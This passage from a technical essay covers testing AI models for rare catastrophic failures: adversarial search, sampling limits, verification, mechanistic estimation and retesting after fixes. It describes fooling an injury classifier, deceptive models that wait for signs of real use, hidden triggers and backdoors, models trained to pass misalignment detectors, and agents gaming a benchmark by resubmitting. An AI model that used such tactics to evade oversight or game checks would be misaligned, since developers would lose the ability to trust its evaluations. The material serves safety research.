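The tool helped contractors find failures in the original classifier about 1.5 times as fast. The team estimated that finding one failure by labelling random sentences would have cost about $10,000, compared with $8 for deliberate search, which took a contractor 13 minutes.

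Retraining roughly doubled the search time, but 26 minutes is still very short. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of the 100,033 test examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both missed so few because the team had set the threshold very low, at around 0.2%. At that setting they also blocked about a quarter of harmless examples, although human raters thought the filtered stories were about as good as unfiltered ones.

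In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The gains were against the kinds of attack used in training, and he thought other attacks would probably still work. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

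The contractors had mostly found much milder cases, such as a sentence implying that someone had been hurt the day before. The team blamed its own instructions, which had told contractors to push the score as low as possible but hadn't told them to look for severe injuries. Many contractors also found a trick that worked and kept using it. A checker who wants to find catastrophic failures has to reward severity and variety, because searchers will otherwise concentrate on whatever lowers the score most easily.

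The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise traces of the tool's edits instead of getting better at spotting injuries. If so, some of the extra search time came from the classifier adapting to one method of attack, and an attacker using another method would not need twice as long. The classifier had only about 300 million parameters, so these times may be very different for a current model.

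### Language models as searchers

A language model can propose candidate inputs much faster than a contractor. Paraphrasing is the simplest approach, but it mostly produces variations on failures that people have already found. Filan also mentions a broader approach from *Red Teaming Language Models With Language Models*, in which a model writes new questions that might cause failures.

Proposed failures still need a reliable check, even when they are easy to generate. If Ziegler's team had used its own classifier to decide which sentences contained injuries, the search could have found only injuries that the classifier already detected and would have blocked. An automated search for failures in the transit model has the same problem if the fast model also grades the answers, so the slow reference or a person still has to confirm the failures.

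The developer can test an automated searcher by planting flaws. For example, the developer could train 20 copies of the transit model, each with a different known flaw, and count how many the searcher finds without access to a list of them. If it finds 18, the developer can be 95% confident that it finds at least about 72% of flaws of that kind. As with planted wrong answers, natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

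### Using the slow reference to search

Christiano proposes that the amplified system also do the testing. The slow reference would receive a question such as "On what input would this fast model fail catastrophically?" and split it into parts. One copy might list unusual kinds of transit system, another write questions about each, and a third judge the fast model's answers. Because the slow reference makes many calls, it can use far more computation to search for a failure than the fast model uses to produce one answer.

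He describes the training as a game in which the tester plays the part of the outside world and the fast model responds. If the result is catastrophic, the tester wins, and the developer adds the case to the fast model's training data and resets the count of the tester's consecutive losses. The fast model acts in the real world only after that count reaches a fixed number.

Christiano thinks the tester only has to perform well on average, because it can run as many tests as it needs. If it fails 10% of the time, 10% of its tests are useless, but this doesn't mean the fast model fails on 10% of inputs.

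We can see how much this matters with a simple calculation. Let w be the share of tests that are useless, and suppose the fast model has at least one catastrophic failure. Let h be the chance that a working test finds it. If the tests are independent, the chance that k tests all miss is

[1 − (1 − w) × h]^k.

With h = 10%, a perfect tester needs 29 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the failure. A tester that wastes 10% of its tests (w = 10%) needs 32, and one that wastes half needs only 59.

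The argument is correct if h is reasonably large, and most of the difficulty is in that assumption. If h is one in a million, the checker needs about 3.3 million tests. If nobody can guess the trigger, h is practically zero and more tests don't help.

The tests also have to fail independently. Suppose 10% of the tester's tests are useless, and these are all the tests about salt mines, because the tester makes the same mistakes about salt mines as the fast model. It will then miss every salt-mine failure, although it works well on the other 90% of tests. The tester is likely to share such mistakes with the fast model, as the slow reference does in an ordinary check. So a good average score for the tester doesn't show that h is high for each kind of failure.

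Christiano's case for a reasonable h depends on making the tester's job "not too hard". If the test splits into subquestions that the model can learn to answer well, the whole test should work well on average. The developer can also stop training once the fast model seems safe and run the tester on that fixed version for much longer. But good answers to the subquestions will find a failure only if the decomposition leads to it, and no general argument shows that it will.

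He also raises a strong objection to his own proposal, which is that a developer will probably miss some failures however hard they test. Suppose it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A week of searching would then find 19 failures, and a search a thousand times as long would find only 29. The outside world is far more complex than any training process and can produce failures that the developer never finds.

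Another researcher replied that a tester with enough extra information might find every important failure, but that it would be very hard to know this had happened, so the developer could still lack good reason to rely on the tester.

### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

A tester can't trigger some failures because it can't write the input, even if it understands what the input would be like. In the earlier example of a ventilation standard adopted in 2028, a tester in 2026 can't quote the standard because it doesn't exist yet. But the tester can describe "a question that cites a ventilation standard newer than 2027".

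Relaxed adversarial training, another of Christiano's ideas, accepts such descriptions in place of actual inputs. The developer asks two things about a description α: how likely a real question is to match it, and how likely the fast model is to fail on a question that does. For any description,

P(failure) ≥ P(α) × P(failure | α).

If 5% of future questions will cite a new standard and the model would misread half of those, the failure rate will be at least 2.5%. It will be exactly 2.5% only if the model fails on no other questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated flaws, describing only one flaw gives a lower limit 1,000 times too low.

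The description needs some restriction. Any model would fail on "a question that makes the model approve a deadly tunnel", because the description already includes the failure. Christiano wanted to exclude such descriptions. Evan Hubinger, who developed the idea further, proposed using the product above as the penalty in training. If almost no real question matches a description, P(α) is tiny, so the penalty is tiny too. In his version, the amplified system supplies the description and estimates both probabilities.

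Estimating P(failure | α) is the unsolved part. An ordinary check runs both systems on a question and compares their answers, but here there is no question to run, so the amplified system would have to examine the fast model's internals to predict what the model would do. Hubinger concluded that this depends on progress in transparency, the study of how models reach their answers.

Christiano gives one reason this may be possible for malign failures. A malign failure requires competent behaviour, and training develops competence only in parts of the model that do something on the training questions. The parts that cause the failure should therefore be active on ordinary questions too, perhaps checking for a condition that hasn't occurred yet. If so, the developer could look for them without the triggering input. Christiano warns that the argument is very subtle. It also doesn't apply to benign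 failures, which don't require competence.

P(α) can also be hard to estimate. A model might fail only when a question contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody knows whether a proof exists, so the amplified system would have to guess how likely one is to appear in a question.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

A search that finds no failures shows how hard they are for that searcher to find. The rule of three can quantify this. Suppose a searcher would find failures at a steady average rate, but finds none in 300 hours. The checker can then be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/300, or one failure per 100 hours. An attacker with the same skills and 10,000 hours might still find up to 100 failures on average.

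The limit applies only to similar searchers with similar tools. Someone who can read the model's weights, or who knows a better trick, may find a failure in minutes. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because searchers usually find the easy failures first and may run out of ideas.

The time it takes to find a failure also can't be converted into a failure rate. If a model fails at random, regardless of the question, 3,000 questions designed to make it fail are no more likely to reveal a failure than 3,000 random ones. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, search time doubled while the number of failures in the random sample stayed at two.

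Ziegler told Filan that the two measurements correspond loosely to the two strategies, discussed earlier, that a deceptive model could use. If the model waits for a sign that it is in real use, a search has some chance of producing that sign. If it fails at random but very rarely, only a very large sample can measure the rate.

A checker who reports an unsuccessful search should say how many hours it took, how many candidate inputs the fast model answered, how many of those the slow reference checked, and whether the searcher could see the model's weights. The checker should also report what share of planted flaws the same searcher found. Without that, readers can't tell whether the search found nothing because the model is reliable or because the searcher is weak.

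## What could support a claim about every input

A clean sample and an unsuccessful search both leave some inputs untested. To draw conclusions about those inputs, a checker needs an assumption connecting them to the tested ones or to something else the checker can examine, such as the model's weights. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions, but so far the results hold only for problems much simpler than judging transit designs.

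### Scrambling the question

For some mathematical functions, a random spot check is enough to get the right answer on every input. Suppose a program should compute a linear function f, which means that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. To find f(x), we don't have to give the program x. We can pick a random number r, ask for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) developed this idea in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*. The numbers wrap round after a maximum, as hours do on a clock, so if r is equally likely to be any number, x + r is too. If the program is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, its answers for r and x + r each have at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so there is at least a 98% chance that both are right, whatever x is.

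For example, let f multiply a number by 37 and keep the last three digits, and suppose the program fails on the ten inputs from 500 to 509. Running the program on 505 always fails. With r = 212, we instead run it on 505 + 212 = 717 and on 212, and get 529 and 844. The difference is −315, and adding 1,000 gives 685, which matches the last three digits of 37 × 505 = 18,685.

Repeating this with 11 independent values of r and taking the majority answer takes 22 calls and reduces the chance of an error to about 1 in 37 million. Voting works much better here than with copies of a language model, which may all misunderstand the same question. Each vote uses fresh random inputs, so the votes fail independently even though they come from the same program. Knowing the ten bad inputs doesn't help an attacker either, because the attacker can choose x but not r.

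A spot check only has to show that the program fails on at most 1% of uniformly random inputs, which takes 300 checks with no failures at 95% confidence. Those 300 checks then support a claim about every input, provided that f is linear and the program doesn't change its behaviour between calls.

The shuffling task from the 2018 experiments partly has this property. We can relabel the 64 elements at random, ask the model about the relabelled shuffle, and translate its answer back. This hides which elements the question is about but not the shuffle's cycle lengths, which are the numbers of repeats after which elements return to where they started. There are about 1.7 million possible sets of cycle lengths, and the model might fail on every shuffle with one unusual set. Testing each set 300 times would take more than 500 million checks, far fewer than one for each of the 10^89 permutations.

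Nobody knows an equivalent for open-ended questions. A checker can reword a transit question or rename its cities, but if the original is about a tunnel through a salt mine, the new version will be too. Replacing the whole question with a random one would remove the salt mine, but the checker would then need a rule for recovering the original verdict from the new answers, as the subtraction above does, and none is known. Splitting the question into parts doesn't solve this, because the parts depend on the original, and an unusual question will usually produce some unusual subquestions.

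### Proving a match with the slow reference

Formal verification tries to prove that a program meets a specification on every input. A single calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 10 and outputs x − 3, or zero if that is negative. Since x − 3 lies between −3 and 7, we know without running the network that the output lies between 0 and 7.

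The same method can be applied layer by layer to a larger network, but the ranges become too wide to be useful. For example, if one part of the network copies x and another subtracts x from the copy, the result is always zero, but the ranges alone establish only that it lies between −10 and 10.

Christiano describes verification as a search in which the adversary may use extra attacks that no real input could produce. In this example, the adversary could set the two copies of x to different values. If it can't cause a failure even then, no real input can. But if it succeeds, the model may still be safe, and the verifier has to look for a tighter proof.

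The larger difficulty is the specification, because nobody can write down what makes a transit verdict good. Christiano suggested using the slow reference as the specification. The proof would then show that the fast model's answer to every question is acceptable by the reference's standard, so verification could turn a slow reliable model into a fast reliable one. The reference could be very slow because it would never have to run in the live service.

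Verifying a fast model on every input requires a mathematical model of the reference, including H if H is a person. Christiano proposed building this model up in rounds. If the developer trusts a model of H and the current fast model X, they can also trust the composite of the two, verify the next fast model against it, and repeat. The first round needs another basis for trust. He suggested starting with a narrow range of questions, with weaker models, or with a simple explicit set of reasoning rules instead of a human.

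Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that this might work in principle but expected it to take a great deal of computation. Verification methods are usually designed to query the specification without limit because each query is assumed to be quick, and here every query means running the slow reference. Christiano replied that a faster specification wouldn't really help. He argued that if the reference takes only somewhat more computation than the fast model, the computation needed for verification should also increase only somewhat. Shah agreed and said he had probably been assuming a really fast model. Shah's assumption seems more realistic for a reference that takes 1,000 times as much computation as the fast model.

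Shah still objected, expecting a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training, with the ratio getting worse as the environment became more complex. Christiano doubted that this was true in general. The property might be easy to satisfy, for instance because every model has a close neighbour that satisfies it, while the task itself might take almost all of the model's capacity. Verification might then add little to the work of training.

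This reply works better for a narrow safety property than for a full match with the reference. A rule against approving tunnels without emergency exits might be easy in Christiano's sense, since a small change to the model could enforce it. Matching the reference's answer to every question isn't easy, as the fast models in the 2018 experiments never reached their reference's accuracy. Even a complete proof would show only that the fast model is as safe as the reference. If the reference approves a deadly tunnel, the fast model can approve it too without violating the specification.

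### Asking the reference before answering

The developer can also accept that the fast model will be wrong on some inputs and try to send those to the slow reference before the user receives an answer. A spot check usually happens afterward. If the fast model instead passes unfamiliar questions to the reference, the user receives the reference's answer from the start.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this can be safe. An agent receives T inputs one at a time, and on each it either acts or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Let μ[t] be the chance that the action at step t avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product

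μ[1] × μ[2] × … × μ[T].

Regret is the mentor's product of μ values minus the agent's. One step with μ = 0 makes the whole product zero, so good performance on other steps can't make up for a disaster.

The agent never observes μ and learns only by seeing what the mentor does. It therefore needs an assumption about the inputs on which it didn't ask. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor takes on one input is almost as safe on a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action on x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

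|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Suppose L is 0.001 per kilometre and two transit questions differ only in that one tunnel is 2 km longer. Using the reference's verdict from one question on the other then raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks about a share of its inputs that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and lets the safe action vary unpredictably between them. Suppose the inputs are a million random numbers between 0 and 1, there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 100 times. It has to guess in at least 99% of the sections, and half of its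 guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average, but the agent makes about half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor also follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. Its regret and the share of inputs on which it queries the mentor fall to zero as T grows. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules and queries the mentor at random times to see which rules are doing well. For each new input, it picks a rule and looks for a similar past input on which the mentor took the action the rule proposes, and it asks the mentor if it finds none.

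The last step could help with triggers. Suppose a string of 12 letters makes the transit model approve a deadly tunnel, and the reference has rejected every similar tunnel. A check for unfamiliar questions might miss this question because it looks like the earlier ones. Under the algorithm's condition, the model would have to consult the reference, because the reference has never approved a similar tunnel.

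The guarantee becomes very weak when an input takes many numbers to describe. If it takes k numbers, the share of inputs on which the agent asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(4k + 2)), and the bound on regret as T^(−1/(2k + 1)). The table gives both values for T = 1 billion inputs, without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing an input | Share of inputs that go to the mentor | Bound on the added chance of catastrophe |
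|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 | 95% | 90% |

Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the theorem provides no practical guarantee for them. Even if each input were a single number, sending 3% of questions to a reference with R = 1,000 would take over 30 times as much compute as running the fast model alone. The share of questions sent to the reference would fall to 1 in 1,000 only after about 10^18 questions. The algorithm must also track every candidate rule, and Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster version exists.

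The assumption about similar inputs is also hard to apply to text. Deleting "not" from a safety report barely changes the text but may reverse the correct verdict. Plaut and colleagues answer that the assumption only has to hold for some numerical representation of the inputs, not necessarily the obvious one, and that the distances could come from an existing detector of unusual inputs. The developer then has to trust the detector, because the model won't refer a dangerous question for help if the detector wrongly classifies it as familiar.

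### Estimating the failure rate from the model's internals

A low enough upper bound on the failure rate can rule out failures completely. If every input has a probability of at least q, a single input that always causes a failure makes the failure rate at least q, so proving that the rate is below q would prove that no such input exists. For a question containing one of the 95 quadrillion strings of 12 letters, q is so small that no sample could prove this. A calculation based on the model's weights might not have this limitation, because it doesn't have to find the input.

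The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate failure rates in this way. In its example, a detector flags an answer as catastrophic only if the answer is too large in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose an analyst finds the internal feature responsible for each direction, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

(1/100)^20 = 10^−40.

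A few thousand inputs would be enough to measure how often each feature is active, but no feasible sample would contain a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a similar example of three independent conditions, each true on one input in a million. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate that all three hold with probability 10^−18, whereas observing all three at once would take about 10^18 samples.

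These estimates depend heavily on the features being independent. If the 20 features always become active together, the true rate is 1 in 100. A trigger could activate them together even if they are almost unrelated on ordinary questions. The estimator therefore has to account for how the model computes each feature, as well as how often the feature is active.

In 2024, the center acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten baselines based on importance sampling. One method Wu and Hilton tested splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. About 65,000 inputs give more than 4 billion combinations, so the method can estimate events that never occurred in the sample. It treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be even though they are uncorrelated. The method beat ordinary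 sampling but not importance sampling.

A more basic flaw in estimating one layer at a time is that it can miss how results from different layers are related. The center gives the example of a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and whose second layer computes the same property again and compares the two results. The results always match, but an estimator that doesn't track how the first was computed will treat them as separate coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

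### Random networks and trained ones

The center reported a clearer success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of successive layers of neurons. They gave the networks random weights and estimated each one's average output on inputs drawn from a bell curve.

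The method starts from a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, statistics that include averages, variances, correlations and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

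For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches an error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, if ε is small enough. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order of cumulants tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

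The method performed especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output was the probability of crossing a high threshold. They then estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

They also used the method for distillation. They adjusted a student network to reduce its estimated difference from the teacher over the whole input distribution, instead of training it on the teacher's outputs for sampled inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The teacher had 16 neurons per layer and the student had eight.

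All these results are for networks with random weights, but a fast model has trained weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the higher-order terms that the method drops can become much more important in a trained network, so the estimator would need extra information about which ones to keep. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which launched a public contest to improve the methods for random networks, says that trained networks are a challenge "even for tiny models".

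The center expects to get this extra information from an explanation of the network's structure. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator that, when given a suitable explanation, does at least as well as random sampling using the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of parameters, and it doesn't have to be understandable to people.

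The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it may not assume the network behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't examined as on those it has. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of 100 sampled inputs, and the only available explanation predicts an average of 0. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known cases and keep the prediction of 0 for all the others until it received an explanation of why the network outputs 1. Under this rule, good behavior on the checked inputs would not be enough to justify trusting a model.

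An explanation is useful only if the developer can find it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build one during training, with a second program that records new structure as it forms and takes about as much computation as the training itself. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues against waiting until training is over, noting that most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. The undetectable backdoors described earlier show that a trained model's weights can hide a failure in a similar way.

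The center has made only partial progress on trained networks, in a two-layer case where training changes only the second layer. It has also done little work on realistic inputs. The calculation for random networks starts from an exact formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for the questions people will ask a transit model.

Even a good estimator might not support a claim about every input. Computing these probabilities accurately is infeasible in general, so the center aims for reasonable best guesses. In one example, a function has N possible inputs and is equally likely to have one failing input or none, and it is infeasible to tell which. The reasonable estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N), but the true rate is either 1/N or zero. The estimate is useful for comparing risks, but it doesn't show that no input fails. The center thinks such estimates could still expose a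 model that sometimes causes catastrophes deliberately, because that model would cause them much more often than a benign model would by accident.

Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is about as easy as training the model. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do its research better than people.

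## Dividing the budget and checking again after a fix

A developer who wants both a limit on the failure rate and a good chance of finding dangerous failures has to divide the available reference answers between random checks, weighted checks and search. Suppose the developer of the transit model can get 30,000 slow reference answers. A reasonable plan is to use 20,000 for questions drawn uniformly at random, 6,000 for the model's answers with the highest risk scores, and 4,000 for adversarial search.

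### One plan for 30,000 reference answers

The search should come first and the uniform sample last. If the search finds a serious failure, the developer will retrain the model, and a uniform sample drawn before then would describe a model no longer in use. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this order to audit a model before and after extra training. They first search a question's rewordings for any on which the trained model has got worse. They draw new, independent rewordings for a statistical test only if they find none.

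For the transit model, the checker could screen 400,000 candidate questions with five fast answers each and send the most suspicious 1% to the slow reference. At R = 1,000, the screening takes as much compute as another 2,000 reference answers. One confirmed failure proves the model can fail, but a search that finds nothing doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate.

*AdaStop* (2026) offers rules for ending such a search early. Its default rule is to stop when the estimated chance that the next check finds a failure drops below c/v, where c is the cost of a check and v is the value of finding a failure. If a check costs $1 and finding a wrong report is worth $100, the search should stop when that chance drops below 1 in 100. If finding an approval of a deadly tunnel is worth $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 10 million, and 4,000 checks are too few to show that the chance is that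 low.

The weighted checks are mainly for finding failures to study. If the model fails on 1 in 10,000 questions and the riskiest 1% of answers contain 90% of the failures, 6,000 checks in that group will find about 54, while the 20,000 uniform checks will find about two. Combining both sets of checks estimates the overall failure rate with a standard error of about 0.25 in 10,000, compared with 0.62 in 10,000 for 26,000 uniform checks. If the 6,000 checks find no failures, the failure rate in the risky group is below 1 in 2,000, so that group adds at most 5 in a million to the overall rate.

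Only the uniform part of the sample puts a limit on the rate of failures that nobody suspected. If it finds no failures, the limit is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. Finding no failures in the other 10,000 checks barely lowers this limit, because all the remaining failures could be among the 99% of answers with low risk scores.

The best split depends on the stakes. The table shows three possible splits, which are matters of judgement.

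| Situation | Uniform | Weighted | Search | Limit if the uniform part is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong report costs $20 | 3,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| A customer requires a rate below 2 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| One failure could kill passengers | 10,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

In the first case, a failure rate of 10 in 10,000 costs 2 cents per report, so a tighter limit is worth little and the developer gains more from finding failures to train on. In the last case, the required rate may be 1 in 100 billion, which no practical sample can confirm. Moving 10,000 checks from the uniform part to search only doubles a limit that was already far too high, but multiplies the search budget by 3.5. The checker should still keep a large uniform part, because searchers tend to miss failures that don't depend on the question.

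### After the developer retrains the model

Suppose the model fails on 2 in 10,000 questions and the uniform sample of 20,000 contains four failures. The developer adds those four questions to the training data. If the model learns only those four answers, it will get every question in the sample right, and a checker who reuses the sample will report an upper limit of 1.5 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The true rate is still about 2 in 10,000, and a fresh sample of the same size would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one failure.

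A sample can lose its value even if the developer never trains on it. When developers see a test score and change the model in response, the next model depends on the test set, as Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) explain in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*. The simplest remedy they consider is a new test set each time. Measuring the average error of each of ten versions to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence overall, would take about 30,000 examples per version, or 300,000 in total.

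Developers can sometimes reuse a sample if they learn very little from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a method for doing this safely, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes revealing only whether each attempt passed. If the developer stops at the first pass, the tenth version is the one they would build after nine fails, whatever questions the sample contains. Only ten versions are therefore possible in ten attempts, so the checker can divide the 5% chance of error among them as if each had its own sample.

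The 30,000-answer plan suits this arrangement because the developer can train on failures from the search and the weighted checks while keeping the uniform sample secret. But drawing fresh samples is safer. The guarantee ends if anyone reveals which sampled questions failed, and the stored reference answers go out of date because iterated amplification changes the reference every round.

Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less harm in practice than theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found little or no overfitting from years of reuse. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old set still did better. Those benchmarks measure average accuracy, though, and reuse can much more easily invalidate a limit that depends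 on whether a sample contains four failures or none.

### Whether the fix reached the cause

Correcting a model's answer to one question may not fix what caused the failure. If the four failures were all about river tunnels, the model may have learned just those four answers, a rule about river tunnels, or that groundwater raises costs, which would also help with tunnels under harbours. To test this, the developer could train on 27 of the 54 failures from the weighted checks and hold back the other 27. If the new model gets all the held-back questions right, the developer can be 95% confident that it still fails on less than about 11% of such questions.

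Varied training targets seem to help fixes generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks per behaviour, and the best method for each behaviour also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Methods developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

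A fix can also leave a failure that occurs only with a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Harmful answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers with that prompt.

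The retraining clearly helped, since failures became rare even with the trigger. But if 1 in 1,000 real questions used that format, 20,000 uniform checks would have only about an 8% chance of finding a failure. After a fix, some of the checks should therefore go to questions resembling the data that caused the problem.

Average scores can hide this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues trained models on debates in which one side argued misleadingly. Compared with models trained on honest debates, these models could score higher on related questions outside the training task, but the audit found more rewordings on which they had got worse.

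### Selecting versions that pass

Trying many fixes also makes it more likely that a faulty version will pass by chance. Suppose the developer trains 150 new versions, all of which still fail on 2 in 10,000 questions, and checks each on its own fresh sample of 20,000. Each version has about a 1.8% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 94%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result, chosen from roughly 150 attempts, is biased upwards for this reason. Some of their agents also exploited luck deliberately by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This accounted for 26 of the 39 attempts confirmed as cheating. The remedy is to draw one more sample after choosing a version. For their final test, Chen and colleagues used an automated audit that had played no part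 in the choice.

A fresh sample removes the effect of luck, but the check may still be unable to detect some failures. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example in which 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains a model to pass the test, the chance would probably stay near 10%, according to the post, because a small change is enough to hide the problem from the test.

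The post accepts that holding the test back from training helps much less if aligned models are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already include many measures related to alignment, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

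Iterated amplification trains the fast model to agree with the slow reference. Training on each disagreement may remove a failure that the comparison can detect, but the undetectable failures remain. Suppose the failure rate is 2 in 10,000 and the comparison detects half the failures. If retraining removes 90% of the detectable failures and none of the others, the failure rate falls to 1.1 in 10,000, but the detection rate falls from 50% to 9%. After 20,000 checks with no detected failures, a checker who still assumed 50% would report an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, when the correct limit is about 17 in 10,000. The checker therefore has to measure the detection rate again after each retraining, using cases that were not used in training, such as tunnels whose final cost is now known.

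### Repeated rounds and repeated looks

Every new version that gets its own limit is another chance for a limit to be wrong. With ten independent samples at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one misleading limit can reach 40%. To keep it at 5%, the checker can allow 0.5% for each round. The clean-sample equation becomes

(1 − p)^n = 0.005,

and since −ln 0.005 is about 5.3, the limit rises from 3.0/n to 5.3/n. With 20,000 checks, that is about 2.6 in 10,000 instead of 1.5. Getting back to 1.5 would take about 35,000 checks per round.

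If the number of rounds is unknown, the checker can give round k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the 5%, because these shares never add up to more than one. The limit is then 3.7/n in the first round and 7.7/n in the tenth.

Engineers of safety-critical software have a stricter rule for testing after a repair. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that Littlewood and Wright advised keeping the old failure in the count and assuming the repair changed nothing. In one example, a program needs 4,602 successful runs to give 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. After one failure and a repair, the required total rises to 9,229 runs, and after two failures it rises to 13,855.

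Those figures use a uniform prior. When Salako and Muhammad specified the prior only partly and took the worst case, one version of the calculation required 46,861 runs with no failures, or 52,320 with one failure. Even this calculation may not be cautious enough for a retrained network, because retraining changes the whole model and can make it worse. A checker could count the old model's failures but not its successes.

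Looking at results while a single test is still running can also cause errors. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies in which researchers looked at their data up to 100 times and stopped as soon as the result was significant. False positives occurred in 37.6% of studies instead of 5%.

A clean-sample test avoids this problem if it ends at the first failure. Suppose the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The limit 3/n falls below that rate only after 10,000 clean checks, and the model has a 5% chance of getting that far. Looking at the results more often doesn't raise that chance, because a single failure stops the test. Wang and colleagues prove that an auditor can therefore stop at any time and report the limit for the clean checks so far. After one failure, however, their method gives no useful limit.

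A checker who wants to continue after a failure can use a running score to test the claim that the failure rate is at least p₀. The score starts at 1. Each clean check multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) and each failure multiplies it by q/p₀, where q is a failure rate below p₀ chosen in advance. If the claim is true, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the score reaches 20, the checker can stop and reject the claim at 95% confidence.

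With p₀ = 3 in 10,000 and q = 1 in 10,000, a clean check multiplies the stake by about 1.0002 and a failure divides it by three. Ruling out p₀ takes about 15,000 checks with no failures, and each failure adds about 5,500. Setting q to zero gives the stricter test, which needs 10,000 clean checks but loses the whole stake at the first failure.

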